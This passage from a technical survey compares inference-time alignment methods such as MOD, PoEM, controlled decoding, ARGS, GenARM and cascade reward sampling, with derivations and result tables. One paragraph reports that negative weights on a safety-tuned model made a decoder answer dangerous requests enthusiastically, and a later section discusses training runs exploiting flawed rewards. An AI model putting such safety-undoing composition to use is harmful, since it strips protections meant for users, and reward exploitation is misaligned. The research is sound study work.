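Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a model's attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Reversing the signs of the matrices that produce both leaves the product unchanged, so the model writes exactly the same text, and mixing its logits with another model's gives the same result as before. But averaging the altered model's weights equally with the original's reduces these matrices to zero, so the layer can no longer tell tokens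 apart. Ordinary tuning would not flip the signs like this, so the example proves only that averaging can fail.

In their experiments, averaging worked, but MOD generally did better. They tuned Llama-2-7B with PPO for one reward at a time. For summaries of Reddit posts, MOD's trade-offs between quality and faithfulness were mostly better than averaging's, and better than those of models retrained for each balance. For a chat assistant, MOD beat averaging on every pair of helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, but retraining gave a better balance of harmlessness and humor. With all three rewards weighted equally, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than averaging's.

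These results cover only reward. MOD always takes the top-scoring token, so it has no distribution over responses to compare with the reference model's. Shi and colleagues instead offer sample responses as a sign that MOD stayed fairly close to the reference model. Beating a retrained model on reward also does not show that MOD approximates that model well.

The weights can also be negative. With two versions of Alpaca-7B, one tuned for better answers and one for safer ones, Shi and colleagues lowered the safer model's weight from 0 to −4 and raised the other's from 1 to 5. The harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the decoder gave enthusiastic answers to dangerous requests. Averaging the two models' parameters in the same proportions produced one word repeatedly. Anyone with access to both models' logits can therefore use a safety-tuned model to make another model's output less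 safe, without training on any harmful text.

They also combined a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for coding with two 13-billion-parameter chat models, although this breaks the assumption that the models share a reference model. With weights of 0.75 on the coding model and 0.1 and 0.15 on the chat models, the combination solved 45.1% of programming problems at the first attempt, up from 41.7% for the coding model alone. It scored 44 in mathematics, above the coding model's 33 but below the chat models' 45.5 and 49.5. With equal weights, its programming score fell to 22.0%, lower than any of the three models scored alone.

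### Fitting the weights to one user

In *Drift*, Kim and colleagues apply the composition rule to individual users. They treat a user's taste as a weighted sum of attributes such as "emotional", "concise" and "technical". Tuning a model for every attribute would be impractical, so they get the log-ratios from prompts. For each attribute, they take a small model's log-probability for a response under instructions to show that attribute, such as to be an emotional assistant, and subtract its log-probability under plain instructions. During generation they add the weighted differences to a large model's logits, much as in proxy-tuning.

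Kim and colleagues calculate the weights from pairs of responses in which the user has chosen the better one. For each attribute, they add up how much more its log-ratio favors the chosen responses than the rejected ones, then scale the vector of weights to length 1. They start with 41 attributes and keep the seven with the largest weights, positive or negative. The calculation is fast, but it ignores overlap, so two attributes with nearly identical log-ratios would both receive full weight. For one user, 50 choices were enough to predict the preferred response in new pairs 70% of the time, while a conventional reward model was less accurate even with 500. Kim and colleagues aim to do better than RLHF with this little data, not to reproduce a particular tuned model.

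### How PoEM predicts a training run

*PoEM*, by Hamidieh and colleagues, aims to match the model that training on the new reward would produce. Its decoder is the same as MOD's when the weights are known and λ is 1. PoEM adds a way to find unknown weights, a score that flags unreliable predictions, and a correction to the strength.

To find the weights, they collect a calibration set of prompts with several responses each and score every response with the new reward. They also compute each tuned model's log-ratio for every response. For both the rewards and the log-ratios, they subtract the average over the responses to the same prompt, because amounts that depend only on the prompt do not affect the optimum. Then they choose the weights that minimize

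sum over responses of (centered reward − β · (α₁ · centered log-ratio₁ + … + α_n · centered log-ratio_n))²

with a small penalty on large weights to keep the fit stable. This is ordinary linear regression, and it needs neither the old reward functions nor any new training. On the simplest of their rewards, weights from about 100 prompts with four responses each were close to those from the full set of 323 prompts.

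A regression always returns some weights, even when no combination of the tuned models resembles the new reward. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore compute a coverage score on calibration prompts left out of the fit:

coverage = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared centered rewards)

A score of 1 means the log-ratios explain the new reward perfectly, and a score near 0 means they explain almost none of it.

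### Correcting the strength

If every training run maximized the RLHF objective without rescaling its reward, the strength λ should be 1. Suppose two uncorrelated rewards each have a standard deviation of 1 among the responses to a prompt. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.71, so a model trained on it should move less from the reference than one trained on either reward alone. Averaging the two log-ratios shrinks them by the same proportion, so λ doesn't need to correct for the difference.

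Common training methods discard this information. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for those responses. DPO uses only which of two responses ranks higher, so halving every reward has no effect on training. With either method, a model trained on the average reward moves about as far from its starting point as one trained on a single reward, so the composition at λ = 1 is too weak. In the example, GRPO would multiply the average reward by 1.41, so λ should also rise to 1.41.

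The general correction is

λ = √( (sum over k of |α_k| · G_kk) / (sum over j and k of α_j · α_k · G_jk) )

where G_jk is the average product of the centered log-ratios of models j and k on the reference model's responses, and the weights are scaled so that their absolute values sum to 1. The numerator measures the size of a typical single log-ratio and the denominator the size of the combination. The correction is 1 for identical models, and it rises as more uncorrelated models enter the average. It requires no information about the model it is meant to predict.

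The evidence fits this account. Hamidieh and colleagues also trained models with a version of PPO that keeps the reward's scale, and the composition of these models at λ = 1 recovered between 0.78 and 1.08 of the directly trained model's reward gain. With GRPO and DPO, the composition fell short at λ = 1, and the shortfall grew as more rewards were combined. The correction raised the median recovery for these two methods to between 0.83 and 1.00.

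### Matching the reward and matching the model

For the main comparison, Hamidieh and colleagues tuned Qwen3-0.6B on 20 simple rewards of the kind described earlier, once with GRPO and once with DPO. They then trained other models directly on 32 mixtures, each combining 2 to 16 of these rewards. They also used PPO to tune models on four public reward models and on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores of a fifth, with 11 mixtures in all.

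They measured success by reward error and relative distance. The reward error is 0 when the composition gains as much reward over the reference model as the directly trained model does, and 1 when it gains none. The relative distance is the composition's KL divergence from the directly trained model divided by the reference model's, with both measured token by token on the directly trained model's responses. A value above 1 means the untuned reference model is closer to the directly trained model than the composition is. The table gives medians over mixtures. The single model is the one tuned on the reward with the largest weight in the mixture, and the last two columns use the true weights.

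| Tuned models | Mixtures | Reward error, fitted weights | Reward error, true weights | Reward error, single model | Reward error, second training run | Relative distance | Closer than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 20 simple rewards | 32 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 32 of 32 |
| DPO, same rewards | 32 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 1.05 | 13 of 32 |
| PPO, four reward models | 8 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 | – | 0.29 | 8 of 8 |
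| PPO, helpfulness and harmlessness | 3 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.07 | – | 0.58 | 3 of 3 |

Training results vary with the random seed, so a second direct training run with a different seed serves as a baseline. This run covered 9 of the GRPO mixtures and 6 of the DPO mixtures. On the nine GRPO mixtures, the composition with the true weights predicted reward about as well as the second run did. Both had a median reward error of 0.12, although the second run was closer on six of the nine.

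Reward is a weak test, however, because in the GRPO experiments a single tuned model earned nearly the right reward, with a lower error than the composition with fitted weights. Distance to the directly trained model is more informative. In both the GRPO and PPO experiments, every composition was closer to that model than the reference model was, and in the PPO experiments every composition was also closer than the single tuned model.

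In the DPO results, the compositions with the corrected strength earned about the right reward, but they were closer to the trained model than the untuned reference model was on only 13 of 32 mixtures. A developer would have learned from them roughly how formal or readable the trained model's text would be, but on most mixtures their token probabilities would have been no better a guide than the untuned model's. At λ = 1, the compositions were closer to the trained model, but their reward was too low.

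Part of the mismatch comes from variation in the DPO-trained target itself. A second DPO run on the same data with another seed had a divergence of 0.54 from the first, compared with 0.69 for the reference model, so it was only somewhat closer to the first run than the reference model was. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of two fixed responses, so many distributions fit the same comparisons equally well, and the one a run reaches may depend on chance. If so, no method could predict the trained model closely from the reward alone. GRPO and PPO train on responses that the model itself generates, which probably constrains its behavior better on the responses it is likely to produce.

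Even the good distances cover only one response per prompt, not the whole distribution of possible responses, because the researchers always chose the most likely token when generating text.

### Mathematics and tool calling

Two further experiments use rewards closer to those used in current training. In the first, Hamidieh and colleagues combined a model tuned to solve problems from the MATH dataset with one tuned to keep its responses short. The correctness reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The length reward was 1 up to 433 tokens, the reference model's median, and fell to 0 at twice that length. They also trained models directly on three mixtures of the two rewards, with correctness weighted at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and tested on 500 problems with four responses each. The combined models had about the same accuracy and response length as the directly trained ones.

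The other experiment tested tool calling, in which a model writes a structured request to an outside program. One reward scored the request from −3 to 3 by comparing it with a correct one, and the other gave one point if the model's reasoning before the request was no longer than 168 words. The mixtures weighted correctness at 1 and brevity at 0.25, 1, 2.263 or 4.

At λ = 1, the composition recovered all of the trained model's reward gain for the three largest brevity weights. But for the two largest, its thinking was shorter than the trained model's, and its distance from that model grew with the weight. The extra shortening did not affect the reward, which stops rising once the thinking is under 168 words. The argument about scale predicts this overshoot. With weights of 1 and 4, the log-ratios add up to a very large change, whereas GRPO scales the combined reward back to the usual size.

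Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 and applying the strength correction reversed the result. The composition then recovered less reward as the brevity weight grew, but at every weight it was closer to the trained model than either tuned model alone was. A developer who set the strength by reward would have chosen the composition that matched the trained model less closely.

### Rewards outside the mixture

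A new reward is seldom an exact mixture of old ones, but combining tuned models only requires that the log-ratio of the model trained on the new reward be close to a combination of the existing log-ratios. Hamidieh and colleagues find that this happens more often than one would expect from the rewards alone.

They measured the effective number of independent directions among the 20 GRPO models. The changes in the models' weights had 19.4, so they barely overlapped. The log-ratios had only 6.3, about half as many as the rewards. Training on quite different rewards had changed the text in similar ways, partly by changing its length. They also took ten models tuned with PPO on different public reward models and predicted each model's log-ratio from those of the other nine. The other log-ratios explained a median of 88% of its variation, while the other rewards explained 50% of the variation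 in the model's reward.

To test how useful this is in practice, the researchers left out one tuned model at a time and tried to reproduce it from the others, without using its responses. They counted a simple reward as covered if its coverage was above 0.3. All ten public reward models scored below 0.3 on a variant of the measure, so the researchers split them at the median instead. The table again gives medians.

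| Tuned models | Coverage | Rewards | Reward gain recovered | Relative distance | Closer than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | covered | 9 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 9 of 9 |
| GRPO | not covered | 11 | 0.22 | 1.04 | 5 of 11 |
| DPO | covered | 9 | 0.69 | 1.28 | 3 of 9 |
| DPO | not covered | 11 | 0.29 | 2.01 | 0 of 11 |
| PPO | upper half | 5 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 4 of 5 |
| PPO | lower half | 5 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 3 of 5 |

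If the upper half of the PPO rewards counts as covered, 7 of the 23 covered predictions and 19 of the 27 others were no closer to the trained model than the reference is. Of these 26 failures, 17 were for DPO. In every set, the rewards with higher coverage had higher median recovery and smaller median distance. But coverage does not guarantee an accurate prediction, since the median recovery for covered rewards was only 0.55 to 0.69.

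The threshold does not apply to other sets of models either. The researchers set it using earlier results from the same tuned models. For the four reward models in the first PPO experiment, coverage was close to zero, but the compositions still recovered 0.56 to 0.83 of the gain, probably because those reward models largely agree.

Raising the strength λ does little for an uncovered reward. With the GRPO models, going from λ = 0.5 to λ = 2 raised the median recovery from 0.18 to 0.64 for covered rewards, but the median for uncovered ones never exceeded 0.26, and the predictions drifted away from the trained model. For the less-covered public reward models, the researchers tried choosing λ by looking at the trained model itself. This gave a recovery of 0.67 but a relative distance of 2.04, which is about twice the untuned model's distance from the trained model.

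The choice of existing models matters more than their number. In one test, the new reward was an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Combining five models, each tuned on a smaller reward model from the same family, recovered the whole reward gain. On 325 of 347 prompts, the combination was also closer to the trained model than a second training run was. Nine models tuned on other groups' reward models recovered only 0.60 of the gain. Combining all 14 recovered 0.88, less than the best of the related models did alone. The test covered only one target, and it was a favorable case because the smaller reward models had learned from the same preference data as the large one.

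### The error bound and rare exploits

The coverage score averages over sampled responses, but a guarantee has to hold for every response. Here δ(x, y) denotes the new reward minus the composed implicit reward, which is β times the weighted sum of log-ratios. Hamidieh and colleagues assume that, for each prompt, δ stays within ε of a fixed value for every possible response. The whole-response composition then scores at most 2ε below the best possible value of the RLHF objective. Changing a reward by at most ε changes any model's score on the objective by at most ε. The bound is 2ε because this change applies once to the true optimum and once to the composition, which is the optimum for the slightly wrong reward.

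The same condition limits the composition's KL divergence from the RLHF optimum to ε²/(2β²). With β = 0.1, this bound is 0.125 nats for ε = 0.05 and 12.5 nats for ε = 0.5. It applies to the sequence-level target, so it doesn't include the decoder's normalization error. It also doesn't cover how far a real training run ends up from the optimum.

Nobody can check δ for every response. What coverage can estimate becomes clear from an exact expression for the divergence:

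KL(composition ‖ optimum) = log(average of exp(δ/β)) − (average of δ)/β

Both averages are over the composition's responses to a prompt. When δ varies little, the right-hand side is approximately the variance of δ divided by 2β². High coverage means that the fit leaves little of the reward's variance unexplained, which suggests a small divergence, provided that the calibration responses resemble those of the composition.

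This reasoning fails when the new reward has a rare exploit. Suppose β is 0.1 and the composition produces a particular kind of response once in a thousand times. A flaw in the new reward scores this response one unit higher than the composed implicit reward predicts, and the prediction is exact for all other responses. The variance formula gives a divergence of 0.05 nats, but the exact value is 3.1 nats because the exponential multiplies the response's weight by about 22,000. The RLHF optimum would produce the exploit 96% of the time, compared with once in a thousand for the composition.

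If the exploit appears at that rate, a calibration set of 400 responses would contain no example of it two times out of three. Coverage and every sample the developer looked at would then be perfect. A training run generates far more responses and reinforces whatever scores well, so it is much more likely to find the flaw.

The experiments hardly test this. Two of the PPO runs exploited their rewards, one trained for harmlessness and one on the public reward model SteamSHP, and Hamidieh and colleagues replaced both with checkpoints from step 100. They also screened the ten models tuned on different public reward models for signs of exploitation, such as emoji or a repeated opening in most responses. These steps give PoEM better models to combine, but they remove the cases in which a developer would most need its predictions to be right. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest using PoEM to preview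 what a candidate reward would do before training on it, and one of the main things such a preview should reveal is whether the reward can be exploited.

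## Controlled decoding and token-level reward models: learning the offset from rewards

MOD and PoEM take their offsets from models already tuned on related rewards. A developer who has only a reward model, or the preference data to train one, can instead build the offset from rewards. The exact offset for a token v after a partial response s is, up to a constant, the soft value V(sv), so the developer needs a model that estimates this value. Several methods score partial responses for this purpose, but most of their scores estimate something other than the soft value.

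### Ordinary reward models on unfinished text

The simplest approach is to apply an existing reward model to unfinished text. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) calls this reward-guided search. At each step, the decoder takes the k most likely tokens under the reference model, appends each one separately to the response so far, and scores the result with the reward model. It adds this score, times a weight, to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. *ARGS* reports an average reward 19.56% higher than that of unguided greedy decoding. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses ARGS as a baseline, with k set to 25 and the weight set to 0.5 or 1.

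If the decoder samples from a softmax over the totals, it is exact when each prefix's weighted score equals its soft value, up to a constant shared by all the candidates. Ordinary training gives no reason to expect this, because the reward model learns only from comparisons of complete responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a model can minimize the training loss while giving partial responses arbitrary scores. For example, if it gave every unfinished response a score of 0 and every finished one the right reward, the decoder would sample exactly like the reference model until the last token.

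A real network generalizes from its training, so its scores for unfinished text will not be random. But it may well score a prefix as if it were a finished answer, and give it a lower score for stopping mid-sentence. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) found that ARGS did poorly on long responses and often produced gibberish as they grew longer.

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) uses a similar decoder, but its reward model learns to predict the reward of the finished text from every prefix. The model processes text from left to right and reuses its earlier computations, so it only has to process one new token to score a candidate. Rashid and colleagues criticize this method together with ARGS, but their theorem does not apply to a loss that covers every prefix. A milder weakness is that the reward model learns from texts the reference model did not write. Rashid and colleagues describe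 the loss as a squared error, so the best prediction for a prefix is the average reward of the training texts that begin with it, and the reference model might continue the prefix quite differently.

Rashid and colleagues propose training the reward model on pairs of prefixes. The first i tokens of the response that annotators preferred count as better than the first i tokens of the other response. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefixes' scores determines the probability that a response beginning with one will beat a response beginning with the other. This probability is a sensible quantity, but it is not the soft value. Rashid and colleagues prove that the resulting decoder draws each token from a ratio of two RLHF optima, one for prefixes of length i and one for prefixes of length i − 1, so it does not match any single RLHF optimum.

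### The prefix scorer in controlled decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, start from an objective for the next token. They define the expected reward of a partial response as

U(s) = average of r over the reference model's continuations of s

For a complete response, U is simply the reward. At each step, controlled decoding (CD) aims for the next-token distribution p that maximizes

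(average of U(sv) over tokens v drawn from p) − β · KL(p ‖ π_ref(· | s))

This is the RLHF objective for a response of one token, with U(sv) as its reward. The derivation of the RLHF optimum therefore carries over, and the unique maximizer is

π_CD(v | s) = π_ref(v | s) · exp(U(sv)/β) / (sum of the numerator over all tokens)

This is the paper's main theorem. The decoder adds U(sv)/β to each logit, where the RLHF optimum needs V(sv).

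To estimate U, Mudgal and colleagues train a prefix scorer, a network that reads a partial response and predicts its expected reward. The first of their two training losses, CD-FUDGE, adapts an earlier method called FUDGE. They sample complete responses from the reference model, score each with the reward model, and train the scorer with squared error to predict that reward from every prefix. A single reward is a noisy target, but squared error is smallest when the prediction is the average, which is U(s). They prove that, under regularity conditions, this training converges to a stationary point of the loss they would use if they knew U exactly.

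The second loss, CD-Q, relies on the fact that the expected reward of an unfinished response is the average of its expected rewards one token later:

U(s) = average of U(sv) over tokens v drawn from π_ref

The scorer's target for each incomplete response is the average of its own current predictions after each possible next token, weighted by the reference model's probabilities for those tokens. For a complete response, the target is the actual reward. This lets the scorer learn from text that another model wrote, though training still requires the reference model's probabilities.

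Mudgal and colleagues remark that their token-level formulation is more restrictive than the one behind RLHF and DPO. The two differ in how they treat the text after the next token. U(sv) is the expected reward if the reference model writes the rest unaided, although the decoder will keep steering it. The soft value accounts for that steering. The derivation of the RLHF optimum showed that the highest achievable value of the objective is β · log Z(x), and the same argument applied to continuations of s gives β · V(s), the best possible reward minus penalty from that point on. The claim in the paper's abstract that CD provably samples from a solution to the RL objective therefore refers to the token-level objective, not RLHF's.

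### Expected reward and soft value

Using the expected reward instead of the soft value gives CD the wrong first-token probabilities in the two-token example, which has a uniform reference model and values of 1, 3, 2 and 2 for exp(r/β). With β = 1, the rewards of aa, ab, ba and bb are 0, 1.10, 0.69 and 0.69. The expected reward is 0.55 after a and 0.69 after b, so CD chooses a first with probability 0.464. The soft value is log 2 after either token, so the correct probability is 0.5.

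The two quantities average the same weights in different ways. Exponentiating U(s)/β gives the geometric mean of exp(r/β) over the continuations, which is √3 ≈ 1.73 after a and 2 after b. Exponentiating V(s) gives the arithmetic mean, which is 2 in both cases. The geometric mean is never the larger of the two, and it usually falls further behind as the outcomes vary more. CD averages before exponentiating, so it undervalues a beginning with one bad and one good ending, even though the decoder can favour the good ending at the next step. Unless β is very small, the gap is roughly

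V(s) − U(s)/β ≈ (variance of the reward over continuations of s) / (2β²)

A smaller β therefore makes the error worse. The table gives the probability of starting with a for three values of β, with the rewards held fixed. The last column gives this probability for Rashid and colleagues' decoder, assuming its reward model has learned the exact prefix preferences from pairs of the reference model's responses.

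| β | RLHF optimum | Expected reward (CD) | Prefix preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.464 | 0.467 |
| 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.429 | 0.434 |
| 0.1 | 0.966 | 0.192 | 0.208 |

As β falls, the optimum concentrates on ab, the best response, so it nearly always starts with a. The other two decoders instead start with a less often. They choose the right token after a, but they seldom generate a first. Earlier, multiplying a tuned model's log-ratio, as DeRa does, left the probability of starting with a at 0.5, so for small β, decoding with expected reward does worse than DeRa in this example.

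*Q♯* (2025) makes the same criticism in general terms. It calls guidance by the reference model's expected reward "not principled" for the KL-regularized objective, because it can lead both to a lower reward and to a larger divergence from the reference model. Its remedy is to guide the decoder with the soft value, which obeys a rule almost as simple as the one behind CD-Q. As *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) sets out,

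exp(V(s)) = average of exp(V(sv)) over tokens v drawn from π_ref

Changing a line or two of the training code would give the right target, but a few very rare responses can dominate the average, which makes the target hard to learn, just as it makes Z(x) hard to estimate. *Q♯* uses distributional reinforcement learning to learn the full distribution of possible rewards instead of their average, and the soft value for any β can be calculated from that distribution. It reports higher accuracy at a smaller divergence than earlier value-based methods. This is the most relevant comparison from 2025 or 2026 because it compares the soft value with expected reward and measures both accuracy and divergence.

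The decoder can also drift far from the reference model over a long response. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) proves that, for rewards bounded by B and responses of up to T tokens, an ARGS or CD decoder's KL divergence from the reference model is at most T · B/β. For rewards between 0 and B, the RLHF optimum has a divergence of at most B/β at any length, because it scores at least as well on the RLHF objective as the reference model does. Its penalty, β times the divergence, therefore cannot exceed the reward it gains, which is at most B. The token-level bound is a worst case, but it grows with length, so a scorer that is harmless over ten tokens may not be harmless over a thousand.

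### How controlled decoding compared with training

Mudgal and colleagues used a small PaLM 2 model to compare CD with PPO, DPO, IPO (a variant of DPO) and best-of-K, which samples K complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. They varied the strength of each method and plotted the reward, or the win rate over the reference model, as a function of the KL divergence from that model. This is fairer than comparing rewards alone, because almost any method can reach a higher reward by moving further from the reference.

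Token-by-token CD gave a better trade-off than PPO, DPO or IPO when the reward was response length, but little improvement over the baselines when the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness. Length is unusually easy to control because the decoder can change it by adjusting one token, the end-of-response marker. The scorers were also less accurate on helpfulness and harmlessness. On test-set pairs of complete responses, they picked the one people preferred 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them.

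Blockwise CD gave the best results, and it adds nothing to the logits. It samples K continuations of, for example, 32 tokens from the reference model, keeps the one with the highest prefix score, and repeats. With K = 6 it matched the length and divergence of best-of-K with K = 50. It clearly beat PPO and IPO on helpfulness and harmlessness, but not best-of-K. Shorter blocks generally gave worse trade-offs, probably in part because the scorer then has to evaluate far more prefixes and compare continuations that differ by fewer tokens. The scorer also worked on larger PaLM 2 models without retraining, even though their continuations, and so their soft values, differ from those of the small model.

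Rashid and colleagues compared several of these decoders on the same tasks. The reference model was GPT-2 Large for summaries of Reddit posts and Zephyr-7B for the general instructions in UltraFeedback. They scored 100 responses per method with a reward model that was not used in decoding. The standard errors are about 0.2 to 0.3 for the summaries and about 0.1 or less for UltraFeedback.

| Method | Reward, summaries | Reward, UltraFeedback |
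|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| CD-FUDGE | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | 0.01 |
| Reward model trained on prefixes | 2.36 | 0.21 |
| Best of 10 | 2.20 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | – |

Training on prefixes helped, and on the summaries the decoder matched PPO. But ARGS beat CD, even though CD's prefix scores have a clear meaning and those of ARGS have no theoretical justification. The table does not show how far each decoder moved from the reference model, so ARGS may have gained its reward by moving further. DPO is a weak baseline here because it scored below its starting model on UltraFeedback. It did better on a third task, dialogue with Llama-2-7B, where GPT-4 preferred its responses to those of the prefix-trained decoder in 59% of comparisons.

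The extra computation the prefix-trained decoder needs depends on the size of the reward model, which has to score ten candidates at every step. Rashid and colleagues estimate that this adds 4.3 times the reference model's computation for GPT-2 Large, but only 0.47 times for Llama-2-7B, which is about twenty times as large as its reward model. Best-of-10 sampling always adds nine times the reference model's computation.

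### GenARM: a reward made of token log-probabilities

Scoring candidates one by one becomes unnecessary if the reward model gives a score for every possible next token at once, as a language model does. In GenARM, Xu and colleagues use a language model π_r as the reward model and define the reward of a response as the sum of its token log-probabilities:

r(x, y) = b · [ log π_r(y₁|x) + log π_r(y₂|x, y₁) + … ]

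where b is a constant that sets the scale. They train π_r on ordinary preference data with the Bradley–Terry loss. The loss is the same as DPO's except that it leaves out the reference model's log-probabilities. During generation, each token needs one pass through the reference model and one through π_r:

π_gen(v | s) = π_ref(v | s) · π_r(v | s)^(b/β) / (sum of the numerator over all tokens)

Xu and colleagues claim that this form of reward can guide a model to any distribution that an ordinary reward model could. The proof sets b to 1 and, for any reward r, defines π_r as the distribution that gives each response the probability exp(r(x, y)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all responses. Log π_r differs from r only by an amount that depends on the prompt, which does not change the optimum. Every reward is therefore equivalent to some log-probability.

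The theorem shows that a suitable π_r exists, but not that training will find it. Suppose that in the two-token example annotators compare aa, ab and ba but never see bb. The comparisons fix the ratios of the first three probabilities at 1 : 3 : 2 and leave the probability of bb undetermined. If π_r gives bb almost no probability, its first token is a about 2/3 of the time, and if it gives bb nearly all the probability, its first token is almost never a. Every value in between fits the data equally well, so the decoder's first token depends on which value training reaches. Real preference data cover a tiny share of the possible responses, so the network's initial weights and the way it generalizes must determine most of the token scores.

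The theorem also concerns whole responses, whereas the decoder normalizes at every token. Summing the ideal π_r over all continuations of a prefix weights them equally apart from their rewards. The soft value instead weights continuations by their probability under the reference model. The two weightings give the same result in the toy model with a uniform reference and β = b, where the decoder correctly chooses a as the first token with probability 0.5. For the larger model in the discussion of emulated fine-tuning, which follows a with another a 90% of the time, the optimal policy chooses a as the first token with probability 0.375, but GenARM would still give 0.5.

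A different π_r would make the decoder exact for that model. It would choose a as the first token with probability 0.375 and the second token as before. But its probabilities for aa, ab, ba and bb would be in the ratio 1 : 3 : 3.33 : 3.33 instead of 1 : 3 : 2 : 2. As a reward model, it would predict that people prefer ba to aa 77% of the time, when the true figure is 67%. The training loss is therefore lower for the π_r that fits people's preferences than for the one that makes the decoder exact. The latter also depends on the reference model, so no single π_r can make the decoder exact for every model it might guide.

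GenARM also differs in practice from the log-ratio methods, where a tuned model's log-ratio is zero before any preference training. GenARM's π_r starts as a copy of a fine-tuned language model, so at equal weights an untrained π_r would already square the reference probabilities and make likely tokens likelier. Part of GenARM's effect could come from this sharpening rather than from learned preferences.

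Xu and colleagues tested GenARM on LLaMA-7B with prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and had GPT-4 compare responses of up to 128 tokens. Against a DPO version of the same model, GenARM won 48.0% of the comparisons and lost 45.1%. With 300 prompts, that is a lead of about nine, which is too small to show which method is better. The penalties also differed: with b = 0.05 and equal weights on the two models, GenARM is meant to approximate the optimum for β = 0.05, whereas the DPO run used β = 0.1.

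In a second experiment, one π_r with 7 billion parameters guided Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion. GenARM did better than DPO at 7 billion and nearly as well at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it recovered more than 70% of DPO's gain in win rate. It also beat best-of-16 at every size, with far less computation. These results are good given that the offset cannot be exact for all three models, but they measure only how a judge rated the responses.

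Later work keeps this form of reward. *UniARM* (2026) uses it to balance several preferences, and *TARo* (2026) trains a small additional network to set the reward model's weight at each token. Varying the weight could in principle compensate for some of the errors in the token scores, but it makes decoding deviate further from the formula that justified adding those scores.

### Transfer Q*: letting a tuned model finish the response

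CD misestimates future reward because it assumes that the reference model will write the rest of the response. *Transfer Q⋆* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) proposes using an already tuned model to finish the response instead. The decoder takes the tuned model's ten most likely next tokens, completes the response from each one with the same model, and scores the complete texts with an ordinary reward model. It then adds each score, divided by a coefficient α, to the tuned model's logit for that token. This avoids the problem of scoring prefixes, since the reward model is only given finished responses.

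Suppose the tuned model in the two-token example is the RLHF optimum for β = 1, and α is also 1. Adding the same reward again should give the optimum for β = 0.5, which starts with *a* with probability 0.556. After an initial *a*, the tuned model chooses *b* three times out of four, so the expected reward is 0.82, compared with 0.69 after an initial *b*. With enough completions to estimate these averages, the decoder starts with *a* with probability 0.533, while CD gave 0.429 for the same target. The decoder still averages before exponentiating, but the error is smaller because rewards vary less across a tuned model's completions than across the reference model's.

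If the available model was tuned for a different reward, Chakraborty and colleagues reweight its completions by exp((new reward − old reward)/β), up to a constant. This corrects the average in theory, but with only one completion per candidate, the weights may be very noisy when the two rewards disagree.

The first bound limits how far the expected reward can fall below the highest possible value. That maximum does not include a KL penalty, so the bound does not establish closeness to the RLHF optimum. A second bound limits the divergence from the untuned model and, like the bound for ARGS and CD, grows in proportion to response length.

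In three experiments with models of about 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 rated the decoder's responses at least as good as the DPO-tuned model's for 70% to 77% of prompts. A gain over DPO is expected because the decoder starts from the DPO model and optimizes the reward further, so it approximates a more strongly tuned model than the one it uses. The decoder also matched or beat a stand-in for CD that had no trained prefix scorer for 65% to 67% of prompts.

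Completing every candidate takes a lot of computation. For a 128-token response, ten completions at each step add about 81,000 tokens. Xu and colleagues cut the completions to 20 tokens and still needed 131 seconds per response, compared with 7 for GenARM. Shorter completions also bring back the original problem, because the reward model again has to score unfinished text.

### Cascade reward sampling: scoring segments

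Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, keep the ordinary reward model but choose where to apply it. They observe that the entropy of a language model's next-token distribution is usually low in the middle of a phrase and high at the start of the next one, so their decoder ends a segment when the entropy exceeds a threshold. In tests on LLaMA-7B, the reward model scored prefixes that ended at these points more accurately than prefixes of fixed length, and its scores correlated more strongly with the reward of the full response. They conclude that the reward model approximates the expected reward U(s) at these points. This partly answers the objection of Rashid and colleagues, but expected reward still differs from soft value.

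The method samples whole segments from the reference model and accepts or rejects them, so it approximates the effect of an offset without computing one. The probability of accepting a segment is

exp( (r(prefix including the segment) − τ) / β ), capped at 1

where the threshold τ rises from slightly above the reward model's score for the prompt to a target for the finished response. If β is 1, a segment that brings the score to one unit below τ has a 37% chance. If the decoder rejects it, it samples another. Below the threshold, this reproduces the factor exp(r/β) from the RLHF optimum, but the decoder makes no distinction between a segment that just reaches τ and one that far exceeds it. It also normalizes at every segment, which causes the same kind of mismatch over whole responses as normalizing at every token.

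Li and colleagues measured decoding efficiency and response quality on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B. The reward scores come from the same reward model that guided the decoding, and GPT-4 also rated each response.

| Method | Reward | GPT-4 rating | Minutes per 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 5.05 | 7.05 | – |
| DPO | 5.23 | 7.25 | – |
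| PPO | 6.59 | 7.38 | – |
| Best of 20 | 7.61 | 7.45 | 237 |
| ARGS | 8.85 | 7.57 | 244 |
| Cascade reward sampling | 12.49 | 7.65 | 48 |

Cascade reward sampling was the fastest of the decoding methods and had the highest scores. Its reward was almost five units higher than that of best-of-20, but its GPT-4 rating was only 0.2 higher. Much of the extra reward is evidently specific to this reward model, so the reward column is a poor measure of quality.

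### Conflicting comparisons with DPO

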